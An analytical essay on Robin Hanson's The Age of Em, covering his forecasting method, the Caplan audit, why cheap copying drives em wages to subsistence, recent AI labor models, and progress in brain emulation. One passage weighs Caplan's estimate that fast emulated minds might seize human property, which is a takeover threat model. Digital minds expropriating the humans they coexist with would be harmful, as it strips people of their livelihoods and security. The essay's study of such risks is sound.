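# Hanson's Age of Em: an economy of copied brain emulations at subsistence wages

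## The brain-emulation scenario and how Hanson forecasts from it

In *The Age of Em*, Robin Hanson (2016) describes a future economy in which copies of human minds, running on computers, do nearly all the work. Hanson is an economist at George Mason University who trained in physics and spent nine years as a research programmer at Lockheed and NASA. He starts from whole-brain emulation, a computer model of a particular brain that is detailed enough to respond to inputs as that brain would. He calls a person who exists as a running emulation an "em". Science fiction writers had used such beings for decades, and philosophers had asked whether they would be conscious, or would be the same person as the original. Hanson mostly sets those questions aside and asks what jobs ems would do, what they would earn, where they would live and how they would get along.

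### What it takes to make an em

Hanson told the science journalist John Horgan, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, that making an em requires three technologies. Computers must be fast and cheap enough to run a model of a whole brain. Brain scans must have enough spatial and chemical resolution to show which cells are present and how they connect. Researchers also need a model of how each type of brain cell turns incoming signals into outgoing ones. Hanson thought none of these was good enough yet, but that all three likely would be within roughly a century. He also thinks it matters which comes last. If cheap computers come last, people will see the change coming and many can take part, but if the cell models do, the change will surprise people and few will take part.

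Hanson uses an analogy from programming to explain why people could emulate a brain without understanding how it thinks. To run an old program on a new computer, a programmer can work out what the program does and write a new version. Alternatively, the programmer can write an emulator, which is software that makes the new computer behave like the old one, and run the old program on it unchanged. Programmers call this porting, and it works even if they don't know how the program does its job. In the analogy, the brain's cells correspond to the old computer.

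Hanson (1994) had already stated in *If Uploads Come First* that emulation requires the brain to consist of small units (synapses, cells or clusters of cells) that have limited internal states and limited ways of affecting one another. Given a good enough model of each unit and a record of how the units connect in one person's head, the assembled model should act as that person would, even if it gets some details wrong. Hanson expected that early models would fail on important details, such as how hormones regulate emotion, and that most of these failures would go mad or attempt suicide. He did not say whether a successful model would feel anything, only that it would have to act as if it did and that many people would therefore believe it did.

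The ignorance of the brain's design that makes porting attractive also limits what anyone can do with an em. Its operators can switch it on and off, copy it, erase it, and run it faster or slower by using more or less hardware. A kilo-em is an em running at 1,000 times human speed. Beyond that, Hanson allows only mind tweaks, which are small changes, comparable in effect to a drug, that people can make without understanding the brain's overall design. He needs this restriction because, if engineers could redesign ems freely, there would be little reason to expect findings about humans to apply to them.

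### From the essay to the book

The 1994 essay appeared in the magazine *Extropy* and used the word "upload" where Hanson now writes "em". It already contained much of the later scenario. Employers copy teams of colleagues as a unit, ordinary people live off their investments, and some uploads regard the end of a short-lived copy as little worse than forgetting what happened at a party. Hanson also calculated that an upload 7 millimeters tall, thinking about 260 times faster than a human, would glow in air from the heat of its own brain.

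Hanson kept working on the idea on his blog, *Overcoming Bias*. The hardback came out on June 1, 2016, and a revised paperback followed on June 5, 2018, with four new sections, 18% more text and 42% more citations. The premise had barely changed since 1994, but the number of consequences he drew from it had grown from a handful in the essay to hundreds in the book, on subjects ranging from cooling pipes to swearing.

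Hanson summarizes the world he expects in the book's *Introduction*. Billions of ems, perhaps trillions, live in a few hot, dense cities, where computer hardware fills about half the volume and pipes for cooling and transport fill the rest. Most ems work in virtual offices for wages that barely cover the cost of running them, and relax in beautiful virtual surroundings. Most belong to one of about a thousand clans, each made up of the copies descended from one scanned human. At any moment most ems are spurs, copies that exist for a short task and then end or retire to a much slower speed. The typical em is a kilo-em, which runs about a thousand times faster than a human, and if it needs a robot body, one about two millimeters tall will feel natural. Humans live far from the cities, mostly in comfortable retirement on their investments in the em economy. The era may last only a year or two,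 which will feel like millennia to its fast inhabitants.

### The forecasting method

Hanson supposes that cheap ems exist, leaves other things as they are, and asks what follows, rather than extending trends. He takes one topic at a time and applies the theories that specialists in that field already accept, from physics and electrical engineering to economics and business, and finally sociology and psychology. He says he tries not to be creative or contrarian, apart from pursuing an odd question at unusual length. In calculations, he uses the most likely value, or a simple one if that makes further analysis possible. The answers must fit together in one consistent "baseline" scenario, from which others can work out variations.

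Hanson makes several assumptions to keep the problem tractable. He told the interviewer Andy Fitch, in *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, that he describes the settled em economy and not the transition to it because a settled state is easier to analyze. He assumes competitive markets with little regulation for a similar reason, since supply and demand then give definite answers. He compares this to looking for your keys under the lamppost, and says theorists do it all the time. When no one is sure why people do something today, such as swearing, he assumes ems will do it too.

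Hanson concedes that strong global coordination could limit the copying of ems. He assumes light regulation in his baseline partly because this simplifies the forecast, and partly because such coordination would need surveillance that he thinks would be hard to manage. The assumption also follows from a principle of Hanson's that the economist Bryan Caplan quotes in *What's Right in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, on the blog Bet On It. Hanson looks first for what is likely to happen "if no special effort is made to avoid it", because he thinks nobody can sensibly push the future in a better direction without knowing where it is heading. Caplan, one of the book's harshest critics, liked this approach. He called the result "hard social science fiction", because Hanson keeps to the known laws of social science as some novelists keep to the laws of physics.

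Hanson's forecast of how long a spur will last shows how he derives a single prediction. The blogger Scott Alexander quotes the passage in his review on Slate Star Codex. Hanson starts from published research on fatigue, which found that mental work lowers performance by about 0.1% per minute and rest restores it by about 1% per minute. An hour of work therefore lowers performance by 6%, which takes six minutes of rest to recover, so roughly a tenth of the working day has to go to breaks. Hanson adds that the time between breaks should not be much more than an hour or two. An emulated brain should tire as the original did, but an em, unlike a human worker, can start each task with a freshly rested copy and end that copy when the task is done. Hanson concludes that employers will design many tasks to take about an hour and that many spurs will last about that long, which for a kilo-em is 3.6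 seconds by an ordinary clock.

This is fairly persuasive, though the arithmetic supports less of it than it seems to. The two rates determine what share of the day goes to rest but not how often ems should rest, since six minutes after one hour is the same share as twelve minutes after two. The figure of an hour therefore depends on the separate claim about the spacing of breaks, and on tweaks not eliminating fatigue. Alexander expects employers to give ems the equivalent of a perfected stimulant. Hanson replies in *Alexander on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, that breaks seem to raise productivity whatever a worker's motivation, and that a wandering mind helps people notice hidden problems and opportunities.

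Hanson expects his analysis to be useful for at least 30% of future situations if his key assumptions hold, and for at least 10% once he allows for the chance that they don't. If the analysis is worthless when the assumptions fail, these figures imply about a one in three chance of something like an em era, though this is only a rough reading because both are minimums. He does not claim that most of his forecasts will come true, and he puts the odds that they are accurate in every respect at less than one in a thousand. He told Horgan that any scenario with at least a 1% chance of happening deserves a book.

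### Can anyone forecast like this?

Hanson answers the common objection that nobody can foresee the social effects of a disruptive technology by listing forecasts that did well. The costs of batteries and solar cells fall along predictable curves. A study of about a thousand published technology forecasts found them significantly better than chance, even 10 to 25 years ahead. Richard Albright's 2002 assessment found that *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, was correct in about 80% of its forecasts on computers and communications and 50% of those on other technology. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy later reviewed Albright's scoring method and found it reasonable. Hanson also thinks an engineer named John Watkins did rather well in 1900 at describing life a century later.

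Alexander thinks Hanson is overstating his case. He points out that, apart from Watkins, these forecasters looked only 10 to 30 years ahead and mostly predicted simple quantities. Only Watkins tried something close to Hanson's project, describing a whole society several generations away. Alexander checked the 28 predictions in Watkins's 1900 article and judged only eight even somewhat correct. Watkins predicted cameras that could send pictures across the world and telephone calls to anywhere, but he also predicted strawberries the size of apples, the extermination of all animals and insects, and an English alphabet without C, X or Q. When he was right, he had generally predicted that people would one day have a technology slightly beyond what his own time could build.

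Eight out of 28 is 29%, close to the 30% Hanson hopes for. The two figures measure different things, and one reader's grading of one article is weak evidence, but Hanson's modest number seems about right for the best case he could find. Other futurists have done worse. In *futurist predictions*, Dan Luu graded several well-known futurists and put Ray Kurzweil's accuracy at 7%.

Alexander thinks Watkins dropped the missing letters because they were inefficient and he assumed that the future would be efficient. Hanson often reasons in a similar way. He argues that em society will be more competitive than ours, so it will adopt better institutions, including the prediction markets he has promoted for decades. But people keep inefficient customs for a very long time, and competition does not always remove them. Hanson does not mention Watkins in his reply to the review. Hanson says that Alexander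 accepts nearly everything within the book's main focus, which is what would happen if cheap ems were the next big change, and that Hanson claims less expertise on how likely or desirable that would be. This fairly describes most of Alexander's disagreements, but the Watkins check is about whether anyone can predict what would follow from such a change, which is where Hanson does claim expertise.

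Alexander also finds it weird that someone who expects to be useful 30% of the time would spend two pages on the swear words of the far future. A long chain of uncertain steps almost certainly includes a wrong one, and a vivid picture can make readers forget this. Hanson shares this worry, but he told Fitch that he offers each detail tentatively and almost never combines several to reach a further conclusion. A reader can reject some details, or assume the opposite, and most of the book still holds.

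### Caplan's five pages

Caplan ended up testing that defense when Hanson asked him for an overall grade in *My Questions For Bryan*, on Overcoming Bias. Hanson wanted to know how well his forecasts matched standard academic theory, accepting the scenario's premises rather than judging their likelihood, and how he would rank if other tenured social scientists had attempted the same task. Caplan answered on Econlib (2016), placing Hanson at the 20th percentile for accuracy and at the 99th or higher for the number of forecasts. He argued that everything depends on which humans get emulated, and that there is no standard theory of that. He expects people to copy the most "robot-like" workers and treat them as slaves, in which case, he said, at least 90% of Hanson's details are wrong.

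Hanson was astonished and could not see how the docility of ems would affect, for example, the size of their cities or the savings from training one worker and then copying that worker. He challenged Caplan to check five random pages.

Caplan used a random number generator to choose pages 189, 216, 241, 304 and 336 from three of the book's six parts, those on economics, organization and sociology. He went through them passage by passage in *Hanson's Predictions*, on Bet On It, and lowered his estimate of how much Hanson got wrong to 80%, though he admitted he wasn't quite sure how to score the exercise. Some of his objections, such as one about city size, don't concern the docility of ems. Hanson expects em cities to be enormous because virtual meetings cause no traffic jams. Caplan replies that telecommuting has had little effect on city size so far, and that virtual beings would have few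 social reasons to live near one another. Hanson answers that em virtual reality would be nearly as good as meeting in person, but only at short range, because fast minds would notice the signal delay across a city.

Hanson did his own count of Caplan's objections in *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias. Caplan had quoted 23 passages. Hanson set aside four: one where they disagreed about the meaning of a word, one that Caplan said he could not judge, and two that Hanson thought Caplan had misread. Caplan disputed 12 of the remaining 19, or 63%. Six of those 12 objections relied on the premise that ems would be robot-like, and Hanson wrote that without it he would be only 31% wrong.

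Neither man's number is very solid. Caplan's 80% does not match his own notes. Even if every passage he did not accept counts as an error, the total is 16 out of 23, or 70%. On the other hand, three of the seven passages he accepted got the verdict "Very vague, but ok", which is not much of a success for a forecaster. Hanson's 31% assumes that Caplan would have agreed with all six of the passages in question if he had dropped his premise. Leaving them out gives six disputed out of 13, or 46%. The sample is also small, and Caplan chose which sentences to quote (Hanson counted about 35 claims on the same pages). Caplan also left out the part on physics, where the personality of ems matters least.

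A bigger sample would fix some of this, but no one could compare the forecasts with what happened, because there are no ems. An audit can check whether a conclusion follows from the premises and from theories that specialists accept. It cannot show whether the premises will come true, or whether theories drawn from biological humans would still hold for people who can be copied. The 63% therefore measures how often one economist disagreed with another.

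The audit is more informative about how the forecasts depend on each other. Six of the 23 passages, about a quarter, depend entirely on a single claim about what ems are like. That fits Hanson's statement that most of the book would survive the loss of any one detail, but it also means that one mistake could undermine a substantial part of the book. Caplan was entitled to challenge this claim. Hanson proposed that critics should grant his premises, and he might say that this is one of them, but it is a forecast, because he argues that competition would select the most productive people and then describes what such people are like. He and Caplan agree on the first step. For the second, Hanson relied on dozens of articles about what makes workers productive, and he says none of them found robot-like workers to be the best at modern jobs. He asked Caplan for citations that did, noting that Caplan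 had so far offered none.

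## Why cheap copying drives wages to subsistence

Economists call a population Malthusian if it keeps growing until income falls to the least that people can live on. Humans have escaped this for the last few centuries because economic output has grown faster than the population. Hanson argues that ems could not escape in the same way. A newly copied em is an adult who already knows a job, so the em population can grow as fast as factories can build hardware that someone will pay for. Caplan considers the Malthusian model a colossal failure for biological humans, but he wrote on Econlib that it "finally comes into its own" once people can copy minds like software.

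### The contract lawyer

Hanson made the argument in 1994 with the example of an em who works as a contract lawyer. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. She doesn't mind whether there are more people like her, and she would keep her job, spouse and possessions, so the copy would start without them. Hanson thinks she might well agree if she expected the copy to find life worth living, which depends on whether its wages, plus interest on any initial savings, would cover some minimum standard of living.

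If lawyers earn well above her minimum, a copy with no savings can borrow the price of its hardware, repay the loan from its wages, and still be glad to exist. The lawyer might also like having her copies for company but dislike competing with them for work. Given all this, there is some lowest expected income at which she will agree to another copy.

An em contract lawyer who is willing to be copied keeps agreeing to more copies as long as lawyers earn more than the minimum she will accept. Each copy adds to the supply of lawyers, so pay falls until it reaches that minimum, and lawyers who want more lose their work. Hanson concludes that many of the original contract lawyers end up without jobs even though there are more contract lawyers than before, and that a large fraction of the new total are copies of one person. Most ems could refuse to be copied without changing the result, as long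 as the few who agree are too numerous to conspire to keep pay high. The argument also applies to jobs for which no em is trained. If the pay is high enough to cover the cost of learning the job, someone will lend the money and copies will learn it.

Hanson expected ems to take over jobs gradually, because people learn most jobs by working alongside colleagues. Early ems would have crude bodies, so janitors should keep their jobs longer than programmers. He also thought that a workforce of near-identical ems might do badly in trades that depend on creativity, which could protect some human jobs permanently, although he suspected that an em with a million copies would try harder to be different.

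### Selection for low pay

So far, wages fall only to the lowest pay that a capable lawyer will accept, which could be far above subsistence. For an em, a subsistence wage is close to the cost of the hardware, energy and cooling needed to run it. Hanson admitted that few people today who would make productive ems would work for that little, so he described two limits at which wages could stop falling. One is set by values and is reached when almost no capable em thinks another copy is worth making at the going wage. The other is set by subsistence and is reached when a lower standard of living would reduce an em's output so much that it could not afford even that lower standard.

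Hanson expects copying to move wages from the values limit toward the subsistence limit. Ems who accept low pay multiply more than those who refuse it, and copies inherit their original's attitudes far more reliably than children inherit their parents'. Lenders speed this up by favoring capable ems with modest demands, who are the most likely to repay. Hanson measures pay per unit of output rather than per hour, so a skilled em who wants more per hour can still outcompete a slower one who wants less.

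Hanson expects selection to favor lineages that invest well, rather than those that live in the greatest possible poverty. Ems who make copies just because they like having them would become numerous for a while, but better investors would end up with more wealth and, in the long run, more copies. These lineages would still pay for leisure or training that raised their output, and would give up only the "frills" that did not.

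In Hanson's lawyer example, wages fall to the lowest wage that any capable lawyer will accept. For wages to fall further, to the cost of running an emulation, some capable people must already be willing to work for very little, or their values must drift that way. Hanson's support for this was a suspicion that human values are varied and flexible enough. This is more likely the more people there are to choose from.

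### The factor of four

Hanson estimates that almost all wages will fall to within roughly a factor of four of the cost of hardware and supporting utilities by the time ems scanned from 1,000 humans are competing for jobs and 1,000 useful mind tweaks are available. Most wages then go to the 1,000 most productive clans, and the ems who earn anything earn about the same.

In *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, an io9 interview, Hanson divided the wage for a type of job into three parts. They are the cost of running the hardware, the cost of training an em for the job divided by the number of trained copies, and whatever extra payoff it takes to get two productive ems to compete for the job. The factor of four presumably allows for the training and the extra payoff. A larger pool of scanned people should shrink the extra payoff, because it makes a second suitable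 candidate easier to find.

An example with invented numbers shows what happens to total pay. Suppose that running an em costs $1 an hour, and that 1,000 lawyers earn $100 an hour before copying begins. Copying then lowers the wage to $4, the top of Hanson's range. The number of lawyers employers hire at this wage depends on the elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly the quantity people buy responds to the price. With a constant elasticity *e*, employers hire 1,000 × (100/4)^*e* lawyers.

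| | Hourly wage | Lawyers employed | Total pay per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before copying | $100 | 1,000 | $100,000 |
| After copying, elasticity 2 | $4 | 625,000 | $2,500,000 |
| After copying, elasticity 0.5 | $4 | 5,000 | $20,000 |

Each lawyer earns 96% less in both cases, but total pay rises 25-fold in one and falls to a fifth in the other. Copying therefore explains why individuals grow poorer, but their total pay grows only if the elasticity is above 1.

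Hanson claimed in 1994 that total wealth would rise, which can be true even if total pay falls. With an elasticity of 0.5, clients get five times as much legal work for a fifth of what they used to spend, and can spend the rest on something else. The book also claims that wages will take a growing share of world income, which is harder to show. For that to happen, employers must replace machines and software with cheap ems on a large scale, as Hanson expected in 1994. If ems and machines turn out to be poor substitutes for each other, the share will fall.

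### Training costs and clan pricing

Hanson compared trained ems to software, which costs a lot to develop and almost nothing to copy. A software company has to charge more than the cost of a copy to recover its investment. He expected some clans to control their copying centrally so that they could do the same.

How much this matters depends on the size of the trade. Suppose training a lawyer costs $1 million and each copy works for 10,000 hours. If there are 625,000 copies, training adds less than a cent to the hourly wage. In a specialty that needs only five lawyers, it adds $20, or 20 times the running cost. A small specialty may also have only one clan, because a second clan won't pay for training if it expects the first to cut its price as soon as it has a rival. The factor of four is much more believable for common jobs than for rare ones, though most ems would presumably have common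 jobs.

Even a monopoly would not necessarily keep wages high. If one clan controlled the whole trade in the example, with running costs of $1 and a demand elasticity of 2, it would make the most profit by charging $2 an hour, less than the $4 assumed above. With an elasticity of 0.5, it would raise its price until clients went elsewhere. Collusion is therefore a serious problem for Hanson's argument only where demand responds weakly to price. Colluding might be fairly easy there, since a few clans can agree more readily than thousands of separate workers can.

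Hanson is less worried about a shortage of volunteers. If few people agree to be scanned, or scans stay expensive, he expects ems to displace other workers more slowly, but still to displace them, because existing ems can learn new trades. Their minds may wear out after a few hundred or a few thousand subjective years, but a clan could save a trained copy while it was still young and make new workers from that copy.

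### Minimum wages and limits on copying

Governments could also try to stop the fall in wages by law. In a 2006 email debate with Hanson, the bioethicist James Hughes argued for controls on copying and labor laws for ems, such as a rule that they must have at least 30% of their computing time for themselves. Hanson and Hughes (2007) agreed in *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* that such laws would mean fewer ems. In the example above, if the elasticity is 2, a minimum wage of $50 would leave work for 4,000 lawyers instead of 625,000. Hughes accepted that there would be fewer ems because he thinks only people who already exist have rights.

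They disagreed about whether anyone could enforce such laws. Hanson imagined an em called John Smith who wants to start a business with 10,000 employees. Hardware for an em costs $1 a year, but the legal wage is $100. If John follows the law, his employees cost him $1 million a year. If he secretly makes 10,000 copies of himself, they cost $10,000 plus the cost of hiding the computers, and the copies are unlikely to report him. To catch him, inspectors would have to check every computer that could run an em efficiently, or know how many people it takes to make each product. Hanson found it hard to imagine regulation raising em wages to more than about ten times their unregulated level.

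Hughes replied that people also evade minimum wages and speed limits today, which is a reason to improve enforcement rather than give up on it. He expected better technology to make monitoring cheaper. Hanson's limit of ten times is only a guess, and the John Smith example is most convincing if hiding is cheap. Ten thousand ems would need power and cooling, and Hanson expects ems to be most productive in dense cities, where a large secret workforce might be hard to conceal.

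National minimum wages would do little to keep wages above subsistence in this scenario, because other countries could still allow cheap ems. Hanson argued that regulation would fail if there were any "free wage zones", so it would require global governance, and Hughes agreed. Hanson told io9 that if most places were slow and cautious about the first ems, the em economy would grow in the few places that welcomed them, and those places would soon dominate the world. He concedes that worldwide limits on copying could keep wages up if governments managed to agree on them and monitor them.

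### Recent models with AI in place of ems

Some economic models from 2025 and 2026 reach similar conclusions about AI systems that are not emulations. Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* (2025) models an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as knowing how to do every kind of useful work with a finite amount of computing. Suppose replicating someone's work takes 10 units of computing, and each unit could produce $3 of output elsewhere. An employer who hires the person saves $30 of computing, so the wage settles at $30. People can also do work that nobody has automated, but they earn less than the computing needed to automate it would cost, because otherwise someone would automate it. Computing keeps growing and the number of people doesn't, so the share of income that goes to human labor falls toward zero.

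*Who Prices Cognitive Labor in the Age of Agents?* (Zhu, 2026) uses the example of a paralegal who reviews contracts, which is very close to Hanson's lawyer example. If an AI system can fully replace the paralegal, the wage cannot exceed λ × *k* × *r*, where *r* is the hourly rent of a chip, *k* is the number of chip-hours the AI needs for an hour's work, and λ is the human's productivity relative to the AI's. With a chip rented at $2 an hour, one chip-hour per hour of work and equal productivity, the limit is $2 an hour. Varying these inputs gives limits of $1 to $10 an hour for the most capable models. Zhu chose the inputs as illustrations, using prices from 2024 and 2025.

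Both models include Hanson's central claim that employers won't pay a worker more than it costs to run a copy that does the same job. They leave out his steps about consent, loans and selection because they treat AI as equipment, which has no values that would set a minimum wage. The argument is therefore simpler for AI than for ems, since competition can push pay straight to the cost of computing.

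Restrepo expects labor's share of income to vanish and Hanson expects it to grow, partly because they classify income differently. Hanson counts payment for an em's work as wages, but if wages are within a factor of four of running costs, at least a quarter of that payment goes to the suppliers of hardware, energy and cooling. Restrepo counts payment for an AI system's work as income from computing.

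The models give different results for human wages. Restrepo proves that total human wages end up higher than before AGI if computing and human skill are the only scarce resources. He reasons that a group of workers could always set up a zone without AGI and produce what they did before. If they would produce more there than their work is worth outside, the economy is not using them efficiently, which his model rules out. The proof fails if the workers also need something like land, because they must compete with the AGI economy for it. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, add that Restrepo starts from an economy with no automation, so his result doesn't show that workers would be better off than they are now.

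Barnett (2025) argues in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* that when AI workers multiply but land and energy do not, each additional worker adds less. Innovation can make up for this for a while, but Barnett expects it to slow eventually. Wages would then fall toward the cost of running an AI, which may be less than the cost of a human's food. Barnett puts the chance of human wages falling below subsistence at about 1 in 3 within 20 years and 2 in 3 within 100. Comparative advantage means that people will still have something to sell, but it doesn't guarantee that the pay will cover their food. Hanson's ems also need land, energy and cooling, so his world is closer to Barnett's than to the special case in which Restrepo's proof holds.

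### Humans who own capital

Hanson doesn't expect most humans to starve, because they start out owning everything else. In his 1994 account, someone whose wealth is spread across all kinds of assets, including shares in the firms that lend to ems, loses wages but gains more from investments, and so could stop working and still get richer. This requires that a large part of em wages go to repaying loans, and that the law let lenders protect themselves, for example by refusing credit to an em whose other copies have deliberately defaulted.

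People must also own the right assets. This is the weak point, because Hanson himself says that most wealth takes the form of people's ability to work. He suggested letting people exchange part of their future wages for shares in mutual funds, but they would have to do this before their wages collapsed. He told io9 that humans without other assets "may or may not get charity from other humans". Ems might also offer them the chance to become ems.

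Hughes wanted a universal basic income. Restrepo suggests either that or treating computing as a public resource and sharing the returns. In 1994, Hanson thought governments under pressure should tax ems and copies rather than ban them, and compensate the people who lose out. He pointed out that these transfers would take from the poor and give to the relatively rich if each copy counts as a person.

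The owners would be a small and shrinking part of the population, but that alone need not make them poor. Caplan argued on Econlib in 2009 that a family can stay rich by having few children and holding land or capital, even as others outnumber it. He thinks it's odd for Hanson to call such people "marginalized", because nobody would use that word for foragers if they owned 90% of the industrial world's assets.

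All of this assumes that ems respect human property. Hanson calls it "a reasonable hope" that humans will become the retirees of the em world. People today don't kill retirees and take their savings, partly because they have ties to them and partly because doing so would threaten the legal and financial systems everyone relies on. Ems retire too, so they would have their own reasons to protect those systems.

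In *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, Caplan objects that fast ems would have many chances to change their minds. He says that if each generation of ems has only a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, the chance is around 40% per human year. That figure requires about 102 em generations per human year, since the chance that humans keep their property through all of them is 0.995^102, or about 60%.

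Caplan's 40% risk requires 102 generations of ems in one human year, which is a lot for typical ems. A kilo-em lives through 1,000 subjective years in that time, so each generation would last less than ten years. With 25-year generations, there would be 40, and the risk would be about 18%. Hanson expects ems to stay competitive at work for up to a few centuries, and with 200-year generations the risk is only about 2.5%. The 40% figure fits ems who are two or three times faster than kilo-ems and replace one another at about the rate humans do. The 0.5% risk per generation is also just an example, and the calculation assumes that it stays the same however long humans have already been safe.

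Hanson used none of these replies. He wrote in *Caplan on Age of Em* that Caplan took him to be offering more reassurance than he could, since a reasonable hope is very different from telling people not to worry. He added that even if humans survive the year or two of the em era, he can say little about what comes after. Caplan answered that he wasn't asking for guarantees, but wanted to know whether his argument was wrong, and if so, why.

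Caplan deserved an answer, and Hanson's 1994 essay contains the start of one. Hanson observed that groups who live, work and trade together seldom turn on one another, while segregated groups do so more often. He therefore advised letting ems live among humans and use the same financial institutions, and warned against taxing them especially heavily or treating them as property. These measures might keep the risk per generation well below 0.5%, but such ties would be hard to maintain with ems who think a thousand times faster than humans and live in their own cities.

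## Whether emulations would come before other AI, and how fast their economy could grow

The wage argument applies to any worker that people can copy cheaply. Hanson's forecasts about clans, spurs and em cities, however, apply only if ems can do almost every job before other AI can, because otherwise employers would have little reason to pay for a scanned human mind.

### Why Hanson expected ems first

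In 2016 Hanson thought cheap ems were about a century away. To estimate when other AI would arrive, he asked experienced researchers he met informally how far their own field had moved toward human-level ability in the previous twenty years. They typically said 5 to 10% of the distance. At that pace the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years, so ems would arrive well before other AI. Hanson didn't expect bigger budgets to speed this up much, because he thought extra research funding usually brings a less than proportional gain in progress.

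Alexander found this unconvincing. Hanson acknowledged that surveyed AI researchers generally expected human-level AI in less than 50 years, but he relied on his own conversations instead. As far as Alexander could tell, Hanson hadn't asked a single neuroscientist about emulation and relied on a few enthusiastic futurists. His evidence about funding came from a study of how government spending on agricultural research affected crop productivity. Alexander also pointed out that engineers have usually succeeded without copying biology. Cars don't have artificial muscles, and the Wright brothers' first plane didn't flap its wings.

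Hanson had some reason to distrust surveys. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Even after GPT-4, AI researchers forecasted a 50% chance of...* describes a survey in which AI researchers gave even odds of "high-level machine intelligence" by 2047 but of "full automation of labour" only by 2116, although the first would seem to imply the second. If a change of wording can move the answer by 69 years, the answer is weak evidence. But informal conversations don't fix that, and the worse problem with Hanson's calculation is that it assumes the next twenty years will go like the last twenty.

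### What other AI has done since

Emulations did not come before other AI. Systems that are not emulations can already do some professional work. "Remote Labor Index" (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) introduced a benchmark that gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent managed 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in "Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2" that Claude Fable 5.2, running at high effort, had reached 41.3%. In software, models now finish tasks that would take a professional a full day, according to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026).

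The share of freelance projects that AI can complete doesn't measure how close it is to human level, and the index leaves out all physical jobs. Still, anyone who expected AI to take two to four centuries would not have expected this much progress after ten years.

Hanson has become less confident that emulations would come before other human-level AI. In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, an interview from when GPT-3 and DALL-E were in the news, he guessed that emulations were only "a bit more likely" than large language models to reach human level first, whereas in the book he gave them a wide lead. He put his median date for human-level AI at about 2150 and offered to bet that it wouldn't come within thirty years. To explain his caution, he recalled that in 1983 new AI demonstrations impressed him so much that he quit graduate school and moved to Silicon Valley to work on AI,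 but human-level AI did not follow. He said that similar demonstrations have appeared every decade since 1950, and that people are bad at judging how much progress is still needed.

Hanson prefers to judge AI by how much of the world's income is spent on it, rather than by demonstrations. At the time this share was very low and rising very slowly, and he said it would be time to worry once it got high. This is a sensible test because it counts only what people will pay for. But in 2026, 80,000 Hours put Anthropic's annualized revenue growth at 8,400%. No company can keep that up for long, and a fast-growing share can still be small, but the share is no longer rising slowly. Hanson was still presenting the em scenario that year, when he gave a talk with the same title as his book at a Foresight Institute event in Puerto Rico.

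### How far emulation has got

Brain emulation has also advanced, though it started much further behind. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), the best survey of the field, distinguishes an emulation, which reproduces a brain's internal workings at some chosen level of detail, from a simulation, which only has to produce the same outputs. A language model trained on someone's diary might imitate that person well, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would probably make one up. An emulation would find the memory or report that it was missing. Hanson's ems have to be emulations because employers are paying for everything the original person knew how to do.

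Ems need computers, brain scans and cell models, and computers are the closest to ready. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons describes a 2024 project at Fudan University that simulated 86 billion neurons, the number in a human brain, on 14,000 graphics chips. The simulation ran at 1/120th of natural speed and covered about five minutes of simulated time. The researchers guessed most of the wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show single cells, so the project tested the hardware but did not copy any person's brain.

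Such hardware is still far too expensive for Hanson's purposes. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 post whose author used Claude for many of the calculations, estimates that one emulation at human speed would need 10,000 to 40,000 H100s (a common AI chip). At the $2 per chip-hour that Zhu used in the paralegal example, this em would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour, or 200 to 800 times as much as a lawyer who charges $100 an hour. If the cost of computing halved every two years, that gap would close in 15 to 20 years. The post also estimates that all the world's AI chips at the end of 2026 could run about 2,000 emulations, or two kilo-ems if the hardware needed rises in proportion to speed.

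Scans of small brains are improving quickly. In September, Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2026) published a wiring diagram of a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*. It took a decade to make and is the largest such map so far, with over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. Januszewski and Jain (2026), who worked on the map at Google, write in *A connectomics milestone* that modeling the human brain "remains out of reach". A human brain has about 500,000 times as many neurons as the map.

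Cost is another measure of how far off emulations are. Zanichelli and colleagues report that mapping one neuron cost about $16,500 in the first worm project and costs about $100 in recent work on larval fish. At $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. Most of that money would pay people to check the computer's tracing of each cell, and Schons reports that a new Google tool cuts this work about 80-fold. He extrapolates that the first human map would cost about $100 billion if checking became almost fully automatic.

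The cell models are furthest behind. A wiring diagram shows which neurons connect but not how each one responds to its inputs, and Zanichelli and colleagues say that inferring function from structure is still unsolved. The alternative is to record living neurons, but nobody has captured every spike from more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. The best optical methods record a million cells about 20 times a second. Schons calculates that a whole human brain would need 17.2 trillion measurements a second, 860,000 times as many. Recording capacity has grown about fivefold per decade since the 1980s, according to *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025). At that rate, closing the gap would take 85 years, not far from Hanson's century. Better ways of inferring function from dead tissue could make such recordings unnecessary, however.

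A March 2026 demonstration by the startup Eon Systems illustrates what the maps can and can't do yet. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that the company had connected a "complete" fly brain emulation to a virtual body. The virtual fly walked toward food, stopped to clean dust off itself, and ate. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a much more limited system. Tastes and touches in the virtual world activate the matching sensory neurons in a simplified model of about 140,000 neurons. The program then reads the activity of a few output neurons, out of more than 1,000 in a real fly, and uses it to set the body's speed and direction. Separate software, trained to imitate real flies, moves the legs. The virtual fly's visual neurons are active but barely affect its behavior, and the model largely lacks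 learning.

An em that couldn't learn couldn't do its job. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* suggests that a brain model with fixed connections might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes. But even Hanson's spurs have to last about an hour, and a lawyer reading a contract has to remember the beginning by the time they reach the end. The rules by which connections change over hours and days depend on chemistry inside the cell. Researchers can't easily observe these rules, because the methods that show single connections in enough detail destroy the tissue.

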